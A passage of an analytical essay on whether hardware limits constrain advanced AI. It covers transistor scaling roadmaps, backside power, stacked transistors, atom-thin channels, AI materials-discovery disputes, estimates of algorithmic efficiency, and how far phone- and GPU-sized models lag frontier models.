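The difference lies in what would happen if processors did stop improving. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), the computation used to train leading models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, while training costs are rising 3.5-fold a year. Most of the growth therefore comes from spending. These figures do not support Dettmers's claim that better GPUs used to cancel out the rising cost of scaling. If computation stopped getting cheaper and companies kept increasing their spending at the same rate, training runs would still grow 3.5-fold a year.

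Spending cannot grow that fast forever, and the one or two years Dettmers predicted scaling would last had not fully passed by late 2026. But even if scaling ended when he predicted, his conclusion would follow only if advanced AI needed more computation than companies could buy by then, and he does not estimate how much it needs.

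## Smaller transistors and the materials they need

Smaller transistors make arithmetic more efficient and leave more room on a chip for memory, though Dettmers complains that they do little to speed up the movement of data. If manufacturers could no longer shrink transistors, AI processors would lose an important source of improvement. Manufacturers used to shrink them mostly by printing finer patterns, but now they also need new transistor shapes, and eventually they will need materials that no factory yet uses for processors.

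### What goes wrong as a transistor shrinks

Current enters a transistor at the source, flows through a channel (usually silicon) and leaves at the drain. The gate lies against the channel, with a thin insulator between them. An energy barrier in the channel blocks the current until a voltage on the gate lowers it. In a short channel, the voltage on the drain lowers the barrier too, and the gate loses control. Engineers estimate how far the drain's influence reaches from

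λ = √[(1/n) × (ε_c/ε_i) × t_c × t_i],

where t_c and t_i are the thicknesses of the channel and the insulator, ε_c and ε_i describe how strongly the two materials respond to an electric field, and n is the effective number of sides that the gate covers. As a rule of thumb, the gate should be about six times as long as λ. For silicon 6 nanometres thick with 1 nanometre of silicon dioxide as the insulator, ε_c/ε_i is 3. A gate on one side then has to be about 25 nanometres long, while a gate on all four sides can be 13.

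Electrons can also pass through a barrier, which is called tunnelling. The probability falls exponentially as the barrier gets longer. A rough calculation for a 0.3-electronvolt barrier in silicon gives odds of about 1 in 80 billion at a length of 10 nanometres and 1 in 300,000 at 5 nanometres. At room temperature, the odds that heat carries an electron over the same barrier are about 1 in 100,000, so tunnelling becomes a serious source of leakage at around 5 nanometres. Semiconductor Digest reports that Intel has built silicon transistors with 6-nanometre gates, half the gate length of the test chip IBM showed in 2021. Tunnelling through the channel is therefore not yet the main obstacle.

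A more immediate problem is that the metal contacts to the source and drain have to fit between neighbouring gates, and a contact's resistance rises as its area shrinks. Design & Reuse's *Roadmap Says CMOS Ends ~2024* describes an old industry forecast that gate spacing would shrink to 24 nanometres and then stop, to leave about 11 nanometres for the contact. Manufacturers' gate spacing is still about twice the 24 nanometres forecast.

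Wires also perform worse as they shrink. Halving a wire's width and height quadruples its resistance per millimetre. In copper wires narrower than about 40 nanometres, electrons also collide more often with the sides, and the lining that keeps copper from spreading into the insulator takes up part of the width. Packing more transistors into the same area without lowering their voltage much also produces more heat per square millimetre.

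### Why "2 nanometres" is not a measurement

Chip manufacturers name each generation of their technology, or node, after a length. According to All About Industries' *The 2-Nanometer Process and the Performance Trap*, these names stopped matching any measurable dimension on the chip around the 22- and 28-nanometre generations. More useful figures are the gate pitch (the distance from the centre of one gate to the centre of the next), the same distance for the finest wires, and the number of transistors per square millimetre.

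| Process | Gate pitch | Finest wire pitch | Million transistors per mm² |
|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC N2 | 48 nm | 26 nm | 313 |
| Intel 18A | 50 nm | 32 nm | 238 |
| Samsung SF2 | 50 nm | 28 nm | 231 |

Jones (2025) complains in *IEDM 2025* that TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures most leading AI processors, gave neither pitches nor a memory cell size when it presented N2. The densities are estimates by the analysis company TechInsights, as reported by Lifeboat Foundation (2025). Lifeboat Foundation gives the Samsung figure for the slightly older SF3, so the Samsung row is the least certain. All three densities are for the most compact logic circuits, and the average across a whole chip is lower.

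At 313 million transistors per square millimetre, each transistor takes up an area of about 57 by 57 nanometres. Geometrically, a "2-nanometre" chip therefore still has a lot of room for smaller transistors.

Intel's recent gain in transistor density came from shortening its standard cells, the small ready-made circuits from which engineers assemble a chip. Tom's Hardware's *Intel details 18A process technology* gives a gate pitch of 50 nanometres for both 18A and its predecessor, Intel 3, and the finest wires in 18A are further apart, at 32 nanometres instead of 30. But the height of the densest standard cells fell from 210 nanometres to 160. Multiplying cell height by gate pitch gives 10,500 square nanometres for Intel 3 and 8,000 for 18A, a ratio of about 1.3, which matches the density gain that Intel advertises.

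### Gates that surround the channel

In a FinFET, the gate covers three sides of an upright fin. The newest transistors replace the fin with a stack of thin horizontal sheets and wrap the gate around all four sides of each one, so the gate controls a short channel better and less current leaks. Designers can also make the sheets wider to carry more current or narrower to save power, as Always Be Curious' *Decoding imec's new industry roadmap for Logic innovation* (2026) explains.

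Intel, TSMC and Samsung are producing these nanosheet transistors in volume. Jones reports TSMC's claim that N2 uses 30% less power than the previous generation at the same speed, or runs 15% faster at the same power, with at least 1.15 times the density. He also noticed that a chart in an early version of TSMC's paper implied a 55% improvement in power efficiency from N3 to N2. TSMC left the chart out of the final version, and Jones could not explain the difference.

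Shrinking no longer guarantees cheaper transistors. N2 wafers were widely rumoured to cost $30,000 each, compared with less than $20,000 for the previous generation. Paying 1.5 times as much for 1.15 times the density would make each transistor 30% more expensive. Jones expected large customers to pay less than the rumoured price. Demand has still been strong. Market Business News' *TSMC forecasts another sales jump after profit rises 68.7%* reports that the 2-nanometre share of TSMC's wafer revenue rose from 3% to 8% in a single quarter of 2026.

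### Power from the back of the chip

Conventional chips bring in power from the front, through 15 or more layers of metal that also carry signals. The power lines take up space that signal lines could use, and some of the voltage is lost on the way to the transistors. Backside power delivery moves the power lines behind the transistors. Manufacturers bond the finished front of the wafer to a support, grind away most of the silicon from the back, and make tiny vertical connections through what remains.

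Intel's 18A process is the first to deliver power from the back of the chip in volume production. Intel (2026) claims that the worst sudden drops in supply voltage are about ten times smaller than with front-side power, which raises the maximum clock speed by 5% to 6%. It also reports that circuit blocks take up 6% to 11% less area, and that wider wire spacing simplifies manufacturing, with up to 42% fewer process steps at two of the lowest wiring layers. Intel says that back-side power and the new gates together cut power consumption by 38% relative to Intel 3 at the same performance.

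TSMC also planned to add backside power to its 2-nanometre transistors in a process called A16, with volume production starting around the end of 2026 and the first products about a year later, according to IT之家's *台积电公布先进工艺路线图*. TSMC claims up to 10% more speed or 20% less power, and Nvidia is reportedly the first customer. TSMC's chairman, C. C. Wei, told investors that some AI accelerators may use backside power while phones do not, according to 聯合新聞網's *台積魏哲家：A14客戶參與比2奈米更活躍*.

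The main side effect is heat. Grinding away the thick slab of silicon, which spreads heat well, leaves the transistors between two stacks of wiring and insulation. Intel's next version, 18A-P, has a bonding layer that conducts heat about 50% better. Intel says this layer, combined with design software that takes heat into account, reduces the temperature rise in the hottest areas by up to 40%.

### Transistors stacked on one another

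Nearly all digital circuits use two kinds of transistor, n-type and p-type, which switch on at opposite gate voltages. Engineers normally place them side by side, with a gap between them that is hard to shrink. A complementary FET (CFET), a design not yet in production, puts one on top of the other.

imec, a chip research centre in Belgium that works with most of the large manufacturers, expects to need them. Tom's Hardware's *Imec's 2026 roadmap details 0.3nm nodes by 2038* gives its projections:

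| Generation | Expected | Gate pitch | Cell height | Pitch × height, relative to N2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N2 | In production | 48 nm | 132 nm | 1.00 |
| A14 | 2028 | 45 nm | 115 nm | 0.82 |
| A10 | 2030–31 | 42 nm | 98 nm | 0.65 |
| A7 | 2033 | 42 nm | 80 nm | 0.53 |
| A5 | 2035–36 | 42 nm | 64 nm | 0.42 |
| A3 | 2038 | 39 nm | 50 nm | 0.31 |

The gate pitch barely changes after 2030, so almost all later gains come from shorter cells. CFETs become the leading option at A7. If everything goes to plan, a given circuit will take up a little under a third of its present area by 2038, so density will double about every seven years, compared with about every two at the height of Moore's law.

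Laboratory CFETs have improved steadily. According to imec's *CFET to complete the nanosheet family in the logic technology roadmap*, imec's first CFETs, in 2020, had a gate pitch of 90 nanometres, which it had reduced to 48 by 2023. The journalist Dave Lammers reports that TSMC has since used CFETs with the same pitch to build a working inverter, a two-transistor circuit that turns a 1 into a 0 and vice versa.

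The lower transistor is harder to connect than the upper one. imec's *CFET technology moving forward, backed by integration efforts and DTCO studies* describes an improved way to reach it from the back of the wafer, which cut its access resistance from 1,753 to 378 ohm-micrometres and increased its current fivefold. The share of lower transistors that survived manufacturing rose from 45% to 85%. That is good progress for a test structure but far from enough for a processor, because a circuit of 100 transistors, each with an independent 85% chance of working, has only about a 1 in 11 million chance of working.

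### IBM's nanostack

In June 2026 IBM (2026) announced its own stacked design, the nanostack, which it describes as the first "sub-1 nanometer" chip technology. That label refers to a 0.7-nanometre node but, as is usual with node names, nothing on the chip is 0.7 nanometres wide. The wires between transistors are about 16 nanometres apart, according to IBM Research's *What is a nanostack*.

IBM makes the two layers of transistors on separate wafers, bonds them with a thin insulating layer, and staggers the transistors like bricks instead of lining them up vertically. This lets it choose a different channel material for each type of transistor. The resulting chip fits nearly 100 billion transistors in an area the size of a fingernail, almost twice the density of the chip IBM showed in 2021.

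IBM projects up to 50% more performance than that chip, or 70% greater energy efficiency, but neither figure is a measurement of a working processor. The meaning of the efficiency figure is also unclear. The wording of IBM's announcement implies 1.7 times as many operations per joule, but its explainer describes 70% less energy use, which would be 3.3 times as many.

IBM Research's *Introducing the first sub-1 nanometer node chip* estimates that an AI processor using the technology could do six times as many operations per second as today's popular processors and cut a three-month training run to a couple of weeks. This larger claim deserves more scepticism. Twice as many transistors running 50% faster would be only a threefold improvement over IBM's own 2-nanometre technology. The remaining factor of two presumably comes from comparing against processors made with older technology, or from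 design changes that IBM does not explain. The training estimate also assumes that memory and networks keep up with the faster processors.

IBM's reported functional test used an inverter, which switched as expected. This shows that the structure can be built and compute, but an inverter is far simpler than a processor. Manufacturers still need bonding layers that conduct heat, better ways to process the back of the wafer, inspection tools that can detect defects inside the stack, and design software for three-dimensional circuits. They also need a new generation of lithography machines, made by the Dutch company ASML, to print the finest wires in one step. IBM says production could begin within the next five years.

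Experts disagree about whether bonding is the best route. imec thinks building both layers on one wafer is probably the fastest way to production, because flipping and bonding wafers distorts them and makes the layers hard to align. But in *IBM's NanoStack Transformational or just another CFET*, TechInsights considers the nanostack's staggered layout a significant improvement on CFETs built on a single wafer. IBM dropped the CFET approach in early 2024 to concentrate on the nanostack.

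### Chips stacked in a package

Manufacturers also routinely put several chips in one package. Most large AI processors sit beside stacks of memory on a silicon base, and since 2022 AMD has sold processors with an extra memory chip bonded on top. The benefit comes mainly from shorter connections, which carry more data for less energy, rather than from better transistors.

Packaging also lets manufacturers use the newest process only for the circuits that benefit from it. They can make the dense logic at 2 nanometres and put memory, power control and external connections on cheaper chips. Intel's planned 18A-PT, a base for stacking such chips, would carry about nine times as much data between chips per unit of area as its predecessor, according to Intel's internal analysis.

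imec expects the base itself to become useful. Always Be Curious reports that its roadmap raises the density of memory on the base from about 40 megabits per square millimetre to 300 by around 2041. That would be 3.75 gigabytes on a square centimetre. (The article prints 37 megabytes, which is the figure for one square millimetre.) Data from that memory would travel millimetres to reach the logic. Stacking makes cooling harder, though, because the heat from several layers has to leave through the same surface.

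### Why on-chip memory has shrunk less

The fast memory on a processor is SRAM. It usually stores each bit in six transistors: four form a loop that holds the bit, and two connect it to the rest of the chip. Designers have packed this cell as tightly as they can for decades, so the techniques that shorten logic cells save less space here. The transistors also have to match, because at this size small random differences between them can make a cell flip when the processor reads it, or keep its old value when the processor tries to change it. Smaller transistors vary more, which limits how far designers can shrink them.

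According to Hardwareluxx's *TSMC nennt Details zu A14-Fertigung im Vergleich zu N2P*, the density of TSMC's compact SRAM improved by only 6% from N5 to N3E and 11% from N3E to N2. Tom's Hardware reports that TSMC's overall density gain of 1.15 times is based on a chip with 50% logic, 30% SRAM and 20% analog circuits. If those are shares of area and the analog circuits did not shrink, logic must have become about 25% denser.

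SRAM made with N2 stores about 38 megabits per square millimetre. *A 37.8 Mb/mm² SRAM in Intel 18A Technology* later reported nearly the same density. At that density, the 100-billion-parameter model from earlier would take up 10,500 square millimetres even at 4 bits per parameter. That would fill about 13 very large chips containing only memory, so AI processors keep most of their parameters elsewhere.

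The outlook has improved a little. TSMC plans a 28% gain for A14 in 2028, which would reduce the 13 chips to about 10. It also plans stacked SRAM from 2029. IBM says its staggered transistors improve SRAM scaling by 40%. All three are still plans for future production, and none would make it practical to fit a large model on one chip.

### Channels a few atoms thick

The formula for λ shows that a thinner channel can be shorter. However, Lammers reports that silicon conducts worse when it is thinner than about 3 nanometres, because electrons scatter off its surfaces. Molybdenum disulphide, tungsten disulphide and tungsten diselenide avoid much of this problem because they naturally form flat sheets less than a nanometre thick, with no broken bonds on the surface. Electrons also tunnel less easily in some of these materials than in silicon.

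In 2011, a group in Lausanne made an influential transistor from a single layer of molybdenum disulphide. But most laboratory devices were large, had oversized contacts to keep resistance down, or used small flakes that a factory could not handle.

In June 2026 imec, ASML and TSMC presented atom-thin transistors on a 300-millimetre wafer, the size that modern factories use. The n-type transistors used molybdenum disulphide and the p-type ones used a tungsten compound. According to Semiconductor Today's *ASML, TSMC and imec present 300mm integration route for industry-ready 2D-material-based transistors* (2026), they were the first atom-thin transistors of either type with a gate pitch of 50 nanometres, about the same as in Intel's 18A process. The channels were as short as 28 nanometres.

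The team reversed the usual order of manufacture. It filled trenches with tungsten to make the contacts, then transferred the atom-thin sheet on top and added the gate last. Both types of transistor switched off at zero gate voltage, as circuit designers want. The p-type ones, made from tungsten diselenide, performed nearly as well as the best laboratory devices, although p-type transistors had long been a weakness of these materials.

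The team counted a transistor as operational if its highest current was more than 100,000 times its lowest, and 94% passed. This test checks only whether a transistor switches, and does not measure its speed or how closely it matches its neighbours. At that pass rate, if failures are independent, all the transistors in a 100-transistor circuit would work only about once in 500 attempts. Some of the channels were also 650 nanometres wide, many times the width of those in a dense logic cell.

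The results do not include a working circuit, not even an inverter, so these transistors are further from use in a processor than IBM's. imec places them near the end of its roadmap, around 2041, although simpler uses in the wiring layers or on the back of a chip could come sooner. The work lets researchers improve the materials on factory equipment at realistic dimensions. Previously, a good laboratory result was weak evidence that a factory could repeat it.

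### Which materials are in the way

| Part of the chip | Usual material | Problem | Possible replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Channel | Silicon | Conducts poorly when very thin | Molybdenum and tungsten compounds |
| Wires | Copper | Resistance rises in narrow wires | Molybdenum, ruthenium |
| Contacts | Metal on heavily doped silicon | Resistance rises as the area shrinks | New metals and treatments of the silicon |
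| Memory | Silicon transistors | Cells have nearly stopped shrinking | Oxide transistors that leak very little, placed above or below the logic |
| Bonding layers | Silicon dioxide | Conducts about a hundredth as much heat as silicon | Insulators that conduct heat better |

The next change in materials will probably be in the wires. Jones expects molybdenum to be used first in the vertical connections of high-performance chips and later in other critical wires. Chipmakers may gain experience with it in flash memory, where SemiAnalysis reports that Samsung has tested molybdenum in place of the tungsten it has long used. Contacts may need better engineering more than a new material, since imec reduced contact resistance almost fivefold by changing how it formed the structure around the contacts.

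New materials take a long time to reach factories, as the replacement of silicon dioxide under the gate shows. By the early 2000s this insulating layer was about 1.2 nanometres, or five atoms, thick, and electrons were tunnelling through it. Hafnium oxide responds to an electric field about five times as strongly as silicon dioxide, so a layer five times as thick gives the gate the same control and leaks far less. Researchers had been studying such substitutes seriously since the mid-1990s. Hafnium oxide worked badly with the silicon gates of the time, so Intel had to replace the gate material as well. It announced a working combination in November 2003 and sold the first processors with it in November 2007.

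New structures take about as long. IBM Research dates its nanosheet to 2015 in one account and 2017 in another. Samsung began manufacturing nanosheet transistors in 2022, and TSMC in late 2025. Molybdenum disulphide has taken 15 years to get from the Lausanne transistor to a realistic test on a full-size wafer, and by imec's schedule it is only about halfway.

### What AI has added to the search for materials

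AI has made one stage of this work, screening candidate materials, much faster. Chemists can use quantum mechanics to calculate whether a proposed crystal is likely to be stable, but each calculation may take hours on a large computer. A neural network trained on earlier calculations can approximate the answer in seconds, so researchers can screen far more crystals.

In 2023 Google DeepMind reported that its system GNoME had found 2.2 million new crystal structures, including about 380,000 that should be stable. The chemists Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri examined the results in 2024 and found little evidence of compounds that were new, credible and useful at the same time. Many were minor variations on known compounds, and some contained radioactive elements too rare for practical use.

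A Berkeley team reported alongside GNoME that its robotic laboratory, A-Lab, had made 41 of 58 target compounds in 17 days, choosing recipes and analysing the products without human help. Josh Leeman, Robert Palgrave, Leslie Schoop and colleagues reanalysed the data and concluded that A-Lab had discovered no new materials. The software had analysed X-ray measurements incorrectly, and the predicted structures gave every element its own place in the crystal, whereas elements in real samples often share places. About two thirds of the claimed successes were probably disordered compounds that chemists already knew.

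Microsoft's MatterGen, which proposes crystals with a property the user specifies, faced a similar objection in 2025. Microsoft's collaborators made one of the crystals it proposed, a tantalum chromium oxide, and measured a stiffness of 169 gigapascals against a target of 200. Another chemist, Mikkel Juelsholt, then argued that the compound had been in the scientific literature since 1972 and was in MatterGen's training data.

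In May 2025 MIT said it had no confidence in the data or findings of a 2024 economics paper whose author had been a student there. The paper claimed that an AI tool had helped scientists at a large company discover 44% more materials, and it had seemed to be the best evidence of a practical effect.

Despite these disputes, the methods may still be useful, because a screening tool can be valuable even if most of its suggestions are bad, provided that somebody can test the good ones. For chips, however, most of the time goes into learning to manufacture with a compound rather than finding it. Hafnium oxide, molybdenum and molybdenum disulphide were all familiar long before anyone proposed putting them in transistors, and molybdenum disulphide occurs naturally as a mineral. The difficulty was learning to deposit them evenly across a wafer, connect them with low resistance and keep them from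 damaging the rest of the chip.

Predicting that a material is stable doesn't help much with making it work in a chip. A layer added above finished wiring usually has to form at no more than about 400 °C, must not contaminate the factory's other products, and has to survive years of heat and current. Engineers find working recipes by varying temperature, pressure and other settings and measuring the results. AI could reduce the number of trials, but a wafer takes around three months to go through a leading factory, so manufacturers would still have to wait for test wafers and reliability results. Outside AI developers would also lack much of the data they need. A former imec employee commenting on the Always Be Curious article points out that companies guard their recipes closely because they cost so much to develop.

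### How much advanced AI depends on the next transistor

Most of the technology in this section played no part in AI's progress up to late 2026. TSMC made Nvidia's H100 and Blackwell chips on its 5-nanometre family of processes, and Rubin on its 3-nanometre family. All three use FinFETs and front-side power delivery.

Some future AI capability could still require newer transistors, but the expected improvements are modest. imec's roadmap shows density increasing about threefold by 2038. TSMC expects logic for high-performance computing to become 2.3 times as energy-efficient between N3P and A12, which it plans for 2029. Either improvement would make advanced AI affordable only if the computation it needs is slightly too expensive today.

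That is possible but unlikely, given how uncertain the requirement is. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders spread their estimate evenly over ten bands, most of them covering a factor of ten. A threefold improvement covers half a band, so their estimate implies about a 5% chance that the requirement falls within it. Present transistors are good enough if advanced AI needs 10^16 FLOP/s, but even the transistors of 2038 will be far too expensive if it needs 10^21. Better chip design, memory and software will widen the range, but none of them requires a new channel material.

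However, for a machine that carries its own processor and battery, such as a phone, a 2.3-fold gain in energy efficiency means 2.3 times as much computation from each charge.

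## Getting the same capability from less computation and smaller devices

Software has been improving much faster than transistors. By most central estimates, the computation needed to train a model of a given ability falls by a factor of at least three each year. Smaller models have also caught up with larger ones from a year or two earlier, so some work that once needed a data centre now runs on a personal computer or a phone.

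### How fast training becomes cheaper

Algorithmic efficiency describes how little computation a method needs to reach a given level of performance. Researchers measure it by fixing a level, such as a test score, and comparing how much computation earlier and later methods need to reach it. If a method from 2024 needs 10^24 FLOP and one from 2025 needs 2 × 10^23, efficiency has improved fivefold. A developer can then train an equally good model with a fifth of the computation, or use the same computation to train a model that would previously have needed five times as much.

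In *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues analysed more than 200 test results of language models from 2012 to 2023. They found that the computation needed for a given accuracy at predicting text halved about every 8 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. That is a 2.8-fold reduction per year, usually rounded to three. Growth in computation still contributed more to overall progress in those years than better algorithms did.

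A later estimate uses a wider range of abilities. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 38 benchmarks into a single capability score C and assumed that

C = k × ln(training FLOP) + b,

where k is how much capability extra computation buys and b is the quality of the algorithms and data. If b rises by Δb in a year, the computation needed for the same score falls by a factor of e^(Δb/k). They measured k on three families of Llama models, each trained with one recipe at several sizes, and got an average of 0.168. Among leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the annual reduction is e^(0.297/0.168), or about sixfold.

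The result depends heavily on k. The Llama 2 family alone gives a fourfold reduction and Llama 3.1 a twentyfold one, because when k is low, more of the observed progress must come from better methods. With statistical uncertainty included, the estimated reduction ranges from a factor of 1 to a factor of 50.

The highest estimate comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). Unlike the other estimates, it measures how quickly training computation falls for developers reproducing a capability level that someone else has already reached. For each of a dozen levels, the paper fits a line through the models that set a new low for training computation. The median reduction was 16-fold a year, and a weighted average was about 60-fold. Individual levels ranged from 2-fold to 30,000-fold, and some of the lines were based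 on only two models.

In the comments on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, a reader suspected that two wastefully trained models had distorted the results. The author removed them, which left the median at 16× per year and lowered the average to 44×, and the reader withdrew the claim. Other objections remained. Newer models may be better tuned to the tests, and reasoning models do more of their work during use, which the training figures leave out. The reader still predicted a 13-fold reduction in the computation needed for one capability level over the following year, and the author considered that quite likely.

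Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* reviews these and other estimates and arrives at an estimate of about tenfold a year, which includes the later stages of training that most studies leave out. Its author, who contributed to some of the earlier estimates, calls the evidence pretty shoddy.

| Estimate | What stays fixed | Annual reduction in training computation | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
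| Ho and colleagues (2024) | Accuracy at predicting text, 2012–2023 | 3-fold | 1.8 to 5.3 |
| Ho and colleagues (2025) | Combined benchmark score, leading models | 6-fold | 1 to 50 |
| Epoch AI | Overall capability (a judgement) | 10-fold | 2 to 50 |
| MIRI | A benchmark score that somebody has already reached | 16- to 60-fold | 2 to 200 (forecast for the next year) |

Much of the disagreement disappears if we separate catching up with an existing model from reaching a new level of capability. A developer who is catching up knows that the goal is possible and can train on text written by the model that got there first. Ho and colleagues excluded models trained that way from their 2025 estimate. The lower figures are therefore more relevant to whether advanced AI can exist at all, and the higher ones to how soon afterwards it could be built with much less computation.

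### Gains that need a lot of computation

These rates would be misleading if better methods helped only developers with large computers. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested this in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* by training small language models and removing one innovation at a time. The innovations they tested produced less than a tenfold gain at small scale, whereas Ho and colleagues' 2024 estimate implied a 22,000-fold total improvement between 2012 and 2023. The gains also overlapped, so the combined innovations produced a 7.9-fold improvement rather than the 21.7-fold predicted by multiplying their separate effects.

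The missing improvement seems to come mostly from the switch to transformers from LSTMs, an older design that reads text one token at a time. In Epoch AI's account of the experiments, the transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as the LSTM at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16 FLOP. Its advantage grew with the amount of computation, so developers benefited more from the switch each year because they were training larger models.

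Gundlach and colleagues extended this trend to the training runs of 2023 and could then account for a 3,360-fold improvement. The transformer contributed a factor of 352, and a better division of computation between model size and data, known as Chinchilla scaling, contributed 3.7. On a logarithmic scale, those two changes make up 88% of the total:

ln(352 × 3.7) ÷ ln(3,360) = 0.88.

The extrapolation covers more than five orders of magnitude, so the exact share is unreliable. The experiments also leave out better training data, which Epoch AI suspects is the largest source of improvement. A tenfold gain each year would compound to about a millionfold over the nearly six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, far more than the differences in their design seem able to explain. Over that period, developers also replaced raw web pages with filtered text and examples generated by other models.

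Better software can replace some hardware. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, from 2025, used about as much training computation as GPT-3 did in 2020 but does much better on a broad test of knowledge. Epoch AI converts this improvement into an efficiency gain of two to five times a year. But developing that software may also take a lot of hardware. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* describes a review by University of Chicago researchers, who found that the largest past advances needed a great deal of computation to develop and validate.

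### How a small model matches an older large one

A model that is cheap to train can still be too large for a phone. To shrink the model itself, developers combine several techniques.

In distillation, a small "student" model learns from the outputs of a large "teacher". Ordinary training text shows only which word came next, but a teacher can give the probability of every possible next word, so the student also learns which other words were plausible. Alternatively, the teacher writes worked solutions for the student to imitate. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of its teacher's performance with 40% fewer parameters and 3% of the training computation, according to Epoch AI. The 3% excludes the computation used to train the teacher.

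Distillation has greatly improved models small enough to run on a phone. In Epoch AI's data on small models, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B scored 26% in July 2024 on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions with four options each. Guessing would score about 25%. In May 2025, an 8-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek had trained on the reasoning of its much larger R1 scored 61%. It also started from a better model, so distillation does not explain the whole gain.

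Developers also train small models on far more text than is efficient for training alone. Training takes about 6 FLOP per parameter per token, and the Chinchilla rule calls for roughly 20 tokens per parameter. Meta trained Llama 3 8B on about 15 trillion tokens, nearly 1,900 per parameter:

6 × (8 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) = 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP.

Under the Chinchilla rule, the same computation would have trained a model with about 77 billion parameters on 1.5 trillion tokens. That model would probably have been better, but it would need almost ten times as much memory to run. Meta in effect used extra computation once, in a data centre, to reduce the memory and computation needed each time the model runs.

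Dividing a model into experts reduces how much memory the processor has to read for each token. *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* (2026), a community article on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, gives the example of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, which has 117 billion parameters but uses only 5.1 billion for each token. On a high-end laptop it generates 40 to 60 tokens a second, while a conventional model with 70 billion parameters generates 8 to 12. The computer still has to keep all the experts in memory, because the next token may use any of them.

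Storing a model's parameters at lower precision takes less space, and people can compress a finished model this way without retraining it. DeepSeek V4 Flash has 284 billion parameters, which take up 568 gigabytes at 16 bits each. A volunteer's version takes up 81 gigabytes by storing most of the experts at about 2 bits per parameter and the more sensitive parts at 8 bits.

Finally, a small model can make up for some of its size by writing out more reasoning. Artificial Analysis' *Sub-32B open weights models now offer GPT-5 level intelligence* (2026) reports scores on the testing company's Intelligence Index, which combines several benchmarks. Alibaba's Qwen3.5 27B scored 37 when it answered directly and 42 when it reasoned first, using four times as many tokens.

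The combined effect can be seen on a computer that hardly changed. The MacBook Pro with the most memory had 128 gigabytes in both May 2024 and May 2026, while its memory bandwidth rose by about half. The best downloadable model it could run went from 10 to 47 on the Intelligence Index, according to a Hugging Face article. The article describes this as intelligence doubling every 10.7 months, but that rate is meaningless because harder questions would have produced a different ratio. The scores are also for uncompressed models, and 4-bit copies typically score one to three points lower. Even so, the rise is far too large for the extra bandwidth to explain.

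### What fits in a phone

A phone, like a processor in a data centre, has to hold a model's parameters in memory and read them for every token. Eight billion parameters at 4 bits each take up 4 gigabytes, so a phone with a memory bandwidth of 80 gigabytes a second can generate at most 20 tokens a second. Because the phone has only one user, it cannot use each read to serve many users at once, as a data centre can.

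| Model, at 4 bits | Memory | Read per token | Most tokens per second at 80 GB/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion parameters | 1.5 GB | 1.5 GB | 53 |
| 8 billion | 4 GB | 4 GB | 20 |
| 8 billion, of which 1 billion used per token | 4 GB | 0.5 GB | 160 |
| 27 billion | 13.5 GB | 13.5 GB | 6 |
| 1 trillion, of which 30 billion used per token | 500 GB | 15 GB | 5, if it fitted |

An iPhone 17 Pro has 12 gigabytes of memory, which the model shares with the operating system and other apps. The 27-billion-parameter model is therefore too large, and the trillion-parameter model would need 500 gigabytes, more than 40 times the phone's memory. Some phones have enough storage to hold it, but that storage can be read at only a few gigabytes a second. At 4 gigabytes a second, the model would take nearly four seconds to write each token.

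Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking pocket-scale inference* tests models on the phone itself. Of 41 compressed models, 33 ran on an iPhone 17 Pro. Scores are averages of five tests, including science questions, mathematics and following instructions, and times are how long the phone takes to read a 1,024-token prompt and write a 256-token reply. The smallest of the leading models, with 230 million parameters, scored 27 and took 0.9 seconds. LFM2.5-2.6B scored 63 and took 8 seconds. LFM2.5-8B-A1B, which has about three times as many parameters but uses only around a billion of them per token, scored 58 and took 5.7 seconds.

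### How far small devices trailed in 2026

In August 2025, models that run on one gaming graphics card matched the best models of 6 to 12 months earlier, according to Epoch AI. The card, Nvidia's RTX 5090, cost less than $2,500. Epoch AI warned that developers are more likely to tune small models to particular benchmarks, so the lag on real work may be longer.

By that measure, the lag was shorter a year later. Willison (2026), in *Qwen 3.8 27B scores 52 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index*, noted that Alibaba's new model was one point behind GLM-5.2, which has 753 billion parameters. At 4 bits, Qwen3.8 27B fits easily in the graphics card's 32 gigabytes. yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, found that OpenAI's GPT-5.4 was the first closed model to reach GLM-5.2's level, about 3.4 months before GLM-5.2 did. Closed models therefore reached that level around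 March 2026, so the model running on the graphics card was roughly five months behind, or slightly more given the one-point difference. For comparison, Epoch AI found that the best downloadable models of any size trailed closed ones by an average of four months in 2026.

This happened sooner than at least one specialist expected. In a 2026 talk, according to AI Engineer's account, Ahmad Osman predicted that one RTX 5090 would offer capability like GLM-5.2's by late 2027, and called the forecast conservative. Qwen3.8 27B nearly reached that level in August 2026 if the index fairly measures what Osman meant, which is doubtful. The model scores 52 only at its highest reasoning setting. Qubrid's *Qwen3.8 27B benchmarks* reports 44 at the medium setting and 35 without reasoning.

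Phones were much further behind. Tunguz (2026) estimates in *Pocket Power* that Google's Gemma 4 E4B, which runs on a phone, matched GPT-4o after 23 months. Tunguz is an investor and the estimate rests on one pair of models, so it is only a rough guide. Some specific skills reach small models sooner. DeepSeek's 8-billion-parameter model scored about the same on GPQA Diamond as OpenAI's o1-mini had eight and a half months earlier, although the score doesn't reflect how long a phone user would wait for an answer.

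| Device | Model | Matched | Benchmark | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer graphics card | Qwen3.8 27B, August 2026 | About GPT-5.4, March 2026 | Intelligence Index | About 5 months |
| Phone | Gemma 4 E4B, April 2026 | GPT-4o, May 2024 | Tunguz's comparison | 23 months |
| Phone-sized model, not timed on a phone | DeepSeek's 8B, May 2025 | o1-mini, September 2024 | GPQA Diamond | 8.5 months |

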